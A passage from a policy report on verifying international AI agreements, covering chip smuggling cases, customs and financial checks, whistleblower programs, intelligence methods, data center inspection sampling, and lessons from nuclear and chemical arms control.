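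An inspecting party drawing up a country's balance sheet also needs to know what crossed its borders. US exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests following a random sample of chips through the paperwork. An auditor would compare the export filing with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (which lists the contents of a shipment and the parties involved) and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The auditor would then investigate any point where the quantities stop matching.

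Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low. Smugglers can forge documents, and chips often pass through small resellers in several countries, whose records the United States cannot easily demand. Avellar and Grunewald expect documentation checks alone to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

Customs totals can be useful even when individual documents are unreliable. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need. States can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because trade statistics often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing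 through a third country.

This comparison may also have been unusually easy. Selling these chips is illegal under US export rules but not under Chinese law, so importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. A government breaking a treaty could leave the chips out of its published statistics.

Payment records could also provide evidence. At the prices above, 10,000 chips cost $300 million to $400 million. US banks already report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, resulting in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. They suggest that banks could flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, and investigators would then compare those purchases with customs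 data.

A buyer can hide a large purchase by splitting it among shell companies. A state could also pay through its own banks, which are unlikely to report the payment to a rival. Financial intelligence is therefore more promising against private smugglers, or states that have to buy abroad in dollars.

Officials can also inspect the goods in person. Under the Blue Lantern program, the US State Department checks commercial arms exports before it grants a license, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues offer the program as a model for AI chips and say it has uncovered violations of US arms export law. A check after delivery doesn't depend on honest paperwork, but as the Super Micro case shows, a smuggler may be able to fake the goods too.

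### A test: chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Their smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of whether outsiders can track chips that someone wants to hide.

The largest case involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department charged three men in 2026, including the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that the men sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of the servers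 reached China in April and May 2025.

Prosecutors argue, in part, that the front company bought far more servers than it could store or use. The charges became public up to a year after the shipments of spring 2025, and long after the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put a hold on shipments to the company. Inspections had not settled the matter. According to the indictment, the defendants set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers for the inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

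Bloomberg journalists found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious, but it does not show that the chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. The comparison was possible only because Nvidia had access to the sites, which a state hiding a program would probably refuse.

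These two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Most of the others are small. One, which led to a plea deal, involved a company called Hao Global and 1,776 chips that are believed to have reached China.

Journalists have sometimes exposed chip smuggling faster than prosecutors. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the policy analyst Gregory Allen says industry sources told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. By mid-2024, reporters from The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks. The networks were still active when Allen testified in 2025, despite the reporting.

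Even a few months may be too slow for an AI agreement, because 10,000 H100s can finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about three days.

### How many chips got through?

Many cases of chip smuggling never come to light, so the total has to be estimated, which Epoch does in two ways. The first starts from the known cases, discounts them because some allegations may be false, and scales up for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined median is 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

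The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The estimate drew partly on 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

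The three estimates are compatible, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the think tank's figure and Epoch used parts of the think tank's method for its second calculation.

Adding the smuggled chips to Epoch's figures for legal purchases gives a rough balance sheet for China at the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought officially | 400,000 |
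| Huawei and AMD chips | 720,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Total | 1.8 million (1.4 to 2.7 million) |

The range for the total reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling. Huawei's Horinger site, with 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, would account for less than 5% of the total. Even the lowest estimate of smuggling would fill 29 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. The balance sheet can show that China has many chips outside official channels, but the remainder is too uncertain to rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

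### Domestic chips and rented computing

Chips made in China for Chinese customers never appear in import records, and they are already a large part of the country's supply. By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Chinese companies publish some production figures, but these may not help much. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the chipmaker SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month in September 2026, measured in eight-inch equivalents. SMIC makes many kinds of chips on those wafers, so the figure does not show how many are for AI, and a reliable count would have to start inside the factories.

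Renting causes the opposite problem. If a Chinese developer trains a model on chips rented in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia. Every customs record can be accurate, and the balance sheet would correctly show that China had not imported the chips. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, a White House official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government has disputed the accusation.

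US export controls had long not covered renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything to the customer. Under a rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

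The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many would take 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a customer just below the limit could break the strictest of the proposed agreements. The rule adds together the capacity of data centers that share workloads, which makes it harder to evade by splitting a large cluster between sites.

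The records the rule creates may be its most useful part for verification. BIS expects suppliers to find out whether a data center's customers have Chinese owners and to keep the evidence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says existing providers above the limit have 90 days to get a license. That gives them until mid-February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the rule works. BIS will decide applications case by case, so some large rentals may continue legally.

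Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two could expose a site that had imported far more chips than it had the electricity to run.

However, making it harder to rent American chips gives Chinese developers more reason to use domestic ones. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors they expect this shift. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is already training its next generation of models on chips it designed itself. If other developers follow, foreign customs and sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's computing capacity.

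## Learning from insiders and intelligence services

A state that makes its own chips and hides them in an ordinary-looking building may leave little for satellites or customs officers to find. But it still needs people to make the chips, wire the building and write the training code, and any of them might reveal the project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that whistleblower programs and intelligence work could each, in principle, verify an agreement on their own. They also call the effectiveness of both "unclear", because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

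### Who would know

Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credit for three large models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The developers did not define "contributor" in the same way, and the lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation, such as data center builders and suppliers. Each group of insiders would see a different part of a covert project:

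| Insiders | What they could reveal | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The purpose and size of a training run | Where the chips are, if they work remotely |
| Builders and designers | The site's location, power supply and cooling | Whether the computers are for AI |
| Technicians and guards | How many chips there are and when they are busy | What the chips are computing |
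| Suppliers | Deliveries of chips and electrical equipment | The final destination, if a front company is the buyer |
| Finance and legal staff | Payments and shell companies | The technical purpose |
| Officials | The decision to break the agreement | Technical details |

An electrician who knows only where a hidden data center is may be more useful than a researcher who knows everything about the project except its location, because inspectors can then visit the site. Hiding a site can also increase the number of insiders. For example, few companies have experience building data centers underwater, so a state that wanted one might have to hire outsiders.

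### Spies, intercepted messages and job changes

Whistleblowers come forward by themselves, whereas an intelligence service has to find its sources and persuade them to help. A recruited source can stay in place for years and answer follow-up questions. States would probably look for such sources whatever the terms of a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect every party to their proposed agreement to keep investigating the others for its own security.

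Intelligence services can also intercept communications. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests monitoring the communications of organizations likely to break the rules, and using financial records to detect hiring or chip rentals. Intercepted messages could reveal that a project exists and who works on it, but they are less likely to show what its chips have computed, especially if the project keeps its computers off the internet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computations without cooperation, though they can learn in broad terms about each other's investments in computing and power.

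AI may change the relative value of these methods. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood intelligence services with disinformation, which would make human sources more valuable. But it also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate.

States could also track specialists, because there are few of them. Scher thinks the researchers relevant to the most advanced AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If they stop publishing, that can be a clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that they were probably working on a bomb.

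Researchers' silence is weaker evidence of a secret project in AI, where companies already keep much of their research private. Job changes are also a noisy signal. If there are 20,000 specialists and one in ten changes jobs each year, an intelligence service has 2,000 moves to investigate. A project that hired 200 of them would be easier to notice if they all disappeared from public view together, so a careful state would leave some in their public jobs, where they could do useful work with few chips. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop.

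### What a whistleblower program needs

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is a program that the US Securities and Exchange Commission runs under a 2010 law. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from their information, and Scher puts its total awards at more than $2 billion. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three whistleblowers who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customer funds a day. Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20% of the settlement.

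The SEC's whistleblower model would transfer poorly to a state that punishes disclosure. An SEC whistleblower reports a company to a government that wants the information, can fine the company and protects the whistleblower from retaliation. In a covert state project, the government itself is breaking the rules, and it controls the police and the courts. It might treat a report to foreign inspectors as treason. Rewards could not be a percentage of a fine unless the state agreed to pay one, so other governments or a treaty body would have to fund them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

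An insider also needs a safe way to make contact. Baker and colleagues note that anonymous internet services such as Tor offer little protection to someone who is under video surveillance or using a compromised computer. They suggest that the agreement require AI companies to regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspecting party has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not give a whistleblower away. Employees could also check their company's declarations about their own work, so even those who knew of no violation might expose a lie.

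These visits would work best for organizations that have declared themselves, because a state would not send staff from a data center whose existence it denies. Those staff would need another way to reach inspectors. Baker and colleagues think that ordinary anonymous channels could still work for people the state is not watching closely. That might include a supplier or an electrician, but probably not the chief scientist.

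Scher suggests asylum for people in serious danger and their families. But asylum helps only those who can leave the country, and a government could forbid its most important researchers to travel or stop their relatives from leaving.

Some insiders may report even without a reward. Scher and colleagues argue that people working on a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure that any incentive would overcome a determined effort to keep staff loyal and poorly informed. Their caution seems right for covert state projects, which have the strongest reason to prevent leaks and the most power to do so.

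### How likely is a report?

A simple calculation shows why large projects might struggle to keep a secret. If each of *n* insiders has the same chance *p* of reporting in a given year, and they decide independently, then:

*chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With 200 insiders and a yearly chance of 0.5% each, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over the two years that a data center might take to build, it rises to 87%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

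| Insiders who know enough to report | If each has a 0.5% yearly chance | If each has a 0.05% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,254 (Gemini's listed contributors) | 99.8% | 47% |

States can lower the odds of a report by compartmentalizing, or telling people only what they need for their own tasks. If only 20 of the 200 people understand what they are working on, the chance that someone who understands the work reports it falls from 63% to 10%. The other 180 might still report something odd, but inspectors would find it harder to recognize its importance.

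Screening removes the people most likely to talk. An average reporting chance of 0.5% among 200 employees could mean that five disaffected employees each have a 20% chance of reporting and the rest have none. The chance of at least one report would still be about 67%, but a security service that identified those five would reduce it to zero. A covert AI project could also copy the controls that the US National Security Agency tightened after Edward Snowden's leaks. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the agency required two people to approve high-risk tasks, watched staff for abnormal behavior and ordered independent audits.

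Fear violates the independence assumption more severely because it affects everyone at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has frightened all 200 insiders into silence. If it has not, each has a 1% yearly chance of reporting. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one report in the first year falls to 43%. Waiting longer adds little because that chance can never exceed 50%, whereas it would reach 95% after three years if the insiders acted independently.

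Staff alarmed by an experiment might also be more willing to report it if they knew their colleagues agreed, and several might come forward together. But there may be fewer staff to do so in future. Baker and colleagues expect projects to need fewer people as AI research is automated, although officials, builders and maintenance staff would probably remain.

### Two programs that insiders exposed and one that an insider invented

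The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge secret weapons program, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments were suspicious, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but did not understand the program's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and supported his account. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the program had existed.

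Before Pasechnik defected, Biopreparat had kept its secret for about fifteen years despite employing tens of thousands of people. Counting only 10,000 of them gives 150,000 person-years of work. At a rate of one report per 150,000 person-years, a project with 200 insiders would have about a 1 in 750 chance of a report each year. This estimate is very rough, but it is still far below 63%. It is uncertain because many of the staff did not know the real purpose of their work, few could travel abroad, and there may have been other informants whom no government has named.

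The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a state can keep a secret from the public for much longer than from a rival. It employed about 129,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who sympathized with communism, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb before the first test in July 1945.

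Human sources can also describe programs that do not exist. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Search teams later found no such laboratories, and in 2011 Janabi admitted that he had lied. He said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein, but he had also been seeking asylum when he first told the story.

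American intelligence had relied mostly on German reports of what Janabi said and had barely questioned him. Powell also cited other sources, but US military intelligence had already identified one of them as a fabricator. For an AI agreement, a delivery record or satellite image that matched an informant's account would therefore be stronger confirmation than a second informant.

### How long could a project stay secret?

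There are few published estimates of how long a covert project could last, and the few models that touch on the question rely largely on assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the risk that a secret nuclear program evades discovery. It assumes a 50% chance of detection when neither the hider nor the searcher has a technological advantage, and sets the rest of its scale using the IAEA's target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), that target applies to declared facilities, so it is a poor guide to hidden ones.

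The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has estimated how much computing capacity China could hide, though not for how long. A reader of its post *additional research for plan a* quotes the estimate that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although a reply to the reader says this is before accounting for detection. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could finish even a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 19 days. The project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

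The historical record is biased because nobody can count the secret programs that were never discovered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives some reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed hidden. States that want a bomb for deterrence or prestige have to tell others that they have it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Neither reason is as strong for AI, since a state could benefit from a secret model without telling anyone.

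### Acting on a tip

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the IAEA identifies suspected undeclared nuclear sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. These agencies share information voluntarily and inconsistently. Other governments have reason to be wary of the tips, because an agency may be biased and its documents may be forged.

False tips could come from people who are mistaken, want a reward or hold a grudge against an employer. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that somebody can independently confirm. This rule would not deter a government from planting false tips to embarrass the inspectors or waste their time. The main US–Russian missile treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, and under a similar quota a few dozen convincing false tips could use up a year's visits.

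True tips are also difficult to use, because acting on them can expose the source. If only a dozen people knew when a shipment of chips would arrive, publishing the date would leave the state looking for the leak with only a dozen suspects. An intelligence service may prefer to pass on just the location and let analysts look for visible evidence there that would justify an inspection. This takes time, and sometimes there will be nothing to see from outside.

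An inspection can replace an informant's word with evidence that governments can discuss openly. In Iran, the IAEA took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which it had learned about from other states. It found uranium particles at all three, and Iran struggled to explain them. A training run leaves no such residue in a building, so inspectors acting on a tip about AI would have to arrive before the state had removed the chips and records.

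## Inspecting data centers

An inspector inside a data center can count the chips, read their serial numbers and see how they are connected, all without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors could start with a register of chips, random checks and security cameras, while secure tracking built into the chips was at least two years away.

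It is much harder to see what the chips have been computing. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Without such logs, inspectors would mainly be checking hardware.

### From declaration to report

Inspectors need a declaration to compare with what they find. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, and wait for approval before making the transfer.

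Avellar and Grunewald describe how inspectors would visit a data center to check exported chips. Beforehand, the data center's owner sends the inspectors an inventory, a map of the server racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On arrival, the inspectors check the identities of those staff. They then compare the number of chips, and the serial numbers of a random sample, with the records. Finally, they photograph the equipment and write a report that lists any discrepancies and the owner's explanations.

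Treaty inspectors would also have to look beyond the listed racks. They could compare the floor plan with the building to find rooms missing from the plan, and check whether the power supply and cooling are too large for the declared chips. They could follow the network cables to see which servers can work together and whether any cable leads to undeclared equipment.

Serial numbers alone are weak evidence, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case show. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. Inspectors could do even better by switching on a chip and verifying its identity cryptographically, though this takes more time.

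Some discrepancies will be innocent, because chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 110 between quarterly updates of the register. If inspectors ignored differences of that size, a state could remove chips gradually and claim they had broken. The draft agreement therefore counts broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

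If a discrepancy remains, another state can file a formal complaint. The accused state then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. That is fast for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run before the explanation is due.

### How many servers to check

An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so a site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers. Inspectors can save time by checking a random sample. If the state has misdeclared a fraction *f* of the servers, for instance by replacing them with fakes, and inspectors check *n* at random, then approximately:

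*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If a fraction *f* of servers is falsely declared, the chance that all *n* random checks land on correctly declared servers is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is about 5%, so inspectors find at least one falsely declared server about 95% of the time.

The required number of checks depends on the misdeclared share and hardly at all on the size of the site. A state can therefore divert more chips from a large site than from a small one at the same risk. The table shows what this means for a site with 100,000 H100s if the missing chips are running somewhere else:

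| Misdeclared share | Missing chips | Time they need for 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance that 300 checks find a fake | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 2.9 days | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 290 days | 26% | About 3,000 |

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every fake they check. If they recognize only half, 300 checks at *f* = 1% have a 78% chance of finding at least one. It may therefore be better to test fewer servers thoroughly than to read many labels.

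The formula also holds only if the sample is random. If the state chooses the servers, it will choose real ones, and the chance of finding a fake is zero no matter how many servers the inspectors check. Telling the state the sample in advance is almost as bad, because technicians can move real servers to where the inspectors will look. The two sides could draw the sample together on the spot, for example by each secretly writing down a number and using the sum to select the racks. This would also stop inspectors from choosing racks they wanted to spy on.

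A state can defeat even random sampling by moving equipment between visits. Suppose two sites each declare 10,000 chips but have only 15,000 between them. If inspectors visit on different days, the state can truck 5,000 chips from one site to the other, and both counts will match the declarations. To prevent this, inspectors would have to visit both sites at once or seal the racks at the first site before going to the second.

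Inspectors who only sample chips from the register cannot find chips that the state left off it. They should therefore also pick racks from the floor and look them up in the register. Neither check can find undeclared buildings.

### Periodic, permanent and challenge inspections

| | What inspectors can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic visits | Missing or extra chips, broken seals, unreported building work | Anything the state does and reverses between visits |
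| Permanent presence | Chips entering or leaving, tampering with monitoring equipment | Forbidden computing that looks like permitted work; other sites |
| Challenge inspections | Chips at an undeclared site | Sites that nobody suspects; small sites emptied in time |

Periodic visits work well for checking inventories, which should change slowly. But an inspector who arrives unannounced on one random day a month has only about a 10% chance of being there during a three-day training run, and would still have to recognize the run.

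Permanent inspectors can watch equipment enter and leave a data center. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant. But staffing a single post around the clock takes about five people, so keeping inspectors permanently on site would be expensive if a country had many data centers.

Challenge inspections are for suspected sites that a state has not declared. Under the draft agreement, the state must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This should work well against large sites. To remove 10,000 H100s in 24 hours, workers would have to carry out nearly one server a minute in front of the officials. A site with 1,000 chips has only about 125 servers, so a state that learned of the request early might remove them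 before the officials arrived. The cooling, wiring and empty racks left behind would be harder to explain, but the state could delete files within minutes.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each state, so the inspecting party would have to save them for its best leads.

### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Inspections are cheaper and more reliable when there are fewer sites to inspect, so Scher and colleagues propose that states gather their AI chips into declared, monitored sites. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, under the same owners, once they had monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into shared buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to encourage owners to cooperate.

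Permanently monitoring a thousand small sites would take 5,000 inspectors, at five people per post. Fifty large sites would need 250 for the same minimal coverage, although the United States and China might each insist on their own teams. Under the draft, states would also be asked to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible and to put sites within 12 hours of an international airport.

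If inspectors cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the draft requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to check continually that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what running chips are doing. A site with 10,000 H100s uses nearly 16 MW when they are all working, but little more than the power needed for lighting and security when they are off. Restarting 1,000 of them would add about 1.6 MW, which a meter on the supply would show immediately. Inspectors could also seal the switches that feed the racks. They would still have to count the chips, because the site's meter would not detect chips that had been moved to another building.

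Data center owners would object to a long shutdown because it could destroy most of the value of their AI chips, which are typically useful for only a few years. Governments would then face pressure to accept weaker monitoring so that the chips could run again.

Gathering chips also leaves a state with large, working data centers that it could use after expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states could then have little time to react. They consider destroying the chips, which would give much more warning, but decide that the benefits of permitted AI use are worth the risk. They also see an advantage in keeping chips in known places, because other states could disable them if necessary. That vulnerability may discourage a government that fears attack from joining.

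### Seals, cameras and video inspections

Inspectors can use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material, along with over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Each seal has a unique identifier, and inspectors check the seal on their next visit for signs that someone has opened or replaced it. In a data center, inspectors could seal racks, spare chips in storage and unused network ports.

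Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that equipment for verifying AI agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's does, because making it completely tamper-proof is unrealistic. This is reasonable as long as someone notices the tampering in time. Inspectors who check seals once a month may discover a broken one weeks after a training run has finished, so important seals would need to send an alarm or be in view of a live camera.

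Avellar and Grunewald examine two ways to inspect a data center by video. In a remote video inspection, the auditor watches live images from cameras that can remain in the building for continuous monitoring. In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as to open a particular rack or find a chip by its serial number. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as medium in effectiveness and an in-person visit as high.

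The main worry about inspecting by live video is that AI could replace the video with a convincing fake. To make this harder, the auditor can give unpredictable instructions, such as asking an employee to hold up a code. The camera can cryptographically sign its images to show that they came from that camera. Fixed cameras can film each other, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. Laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors have used alongside cameras, can detect movement around guarded equipment. With these measures combined, a state would have to deceive several independent systems at once.

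These safeguards are better at showing that a video is live than that the equipment in it is real. A genuine camera can film a replica server, and a state that controls the building has time to stage a convincing scene. Avellar and Grunewald's ratings are for export enforcement, where the opponent is usually a company or a smuggling network. Against a state, video is probably most useful between visits, to show that a rack has not moved since inspectors tested it in person.

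### Lessons from arms control

The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each conduct up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. Data center inspections could follow the same order, with the state committing to an inventory before it knows which racks inspectors will open. But 18 visits a year would cover less than a fifth of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue.

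New START also shows how easily inspections can end. The United States and Russia suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. After the inspections stopped, the United States could still monitor Russian missile silos by satellite, but satellite images could not reveal whether a known data center had begun a forbidden training run.

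The IAEA's experience in North Korea shows the risk of relying on seals. In December 2002, North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. Other countries learned of this almost at once, but North Korea still went on to produce plutonium for weapons. That took months, whereas a state that did the same at a data center full of working chips could be using them for prohibited work within days.

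The IAEA's early inspections in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before 1991. The agency now considers a much wider range of information about each state. Similarly, inspectors could learn little about a hidden data center from perfect inventories at declared ones.

The usual model for inspecting hidden sites is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. No member is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that demands an inspection risks retaliation, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well the procedure would work against an uncooperative host. It is also slow,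 since the host can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is faster, but it weakens the right to inspect in another way. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The AI draft requires the consensus of its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, as North Korea's refusal of a special IAEA inspection did in 1993, but inspectors still would not know what was in the building. Adopting the convention's voting rule would remove this problem, if the two governments accepted it.

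### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Governments and companies have good reason to fear what inspectors might learn. A data center may hold unreleased models, customer data or classified military work, and even its layout could help a competitor. Inspectors have also been involved in spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

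Inspections usually protect confidential information through managed access, in which the host hides whatever the inspectors do not need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets hosts cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at former missile factories could weigh and in some cases X-ray departing vehicles but could not go inside. At a data center, hosts could turn off screens and cover customers' names, and the inspecting party could point its cameras at doors and racks.

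Instruments can be designed to limit what inspectors learn. A scanner could compare a serial number with the register and show only whether it matches. A power meter could report only whether the site had stayed below a limit. But inspectors would worry that a device built by the host might always report compliance, and the host would worry that a device built by the inspectors might secretly transmit data. The two sides could build several identical devices together, take some apart at random to check them, and use the rest. A failed check reported without detail would give inspectors little to investigate, so the agreement would have to specify what further access it entitled them to.

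Restricted instruments matter especially for the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. Under it, inspectors must report only what is relevant to compliance, but the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Confidentiality rules within that body would therefore not keep either country's secrets from the other, so the only safe way to protect a secret would be not to collect it.

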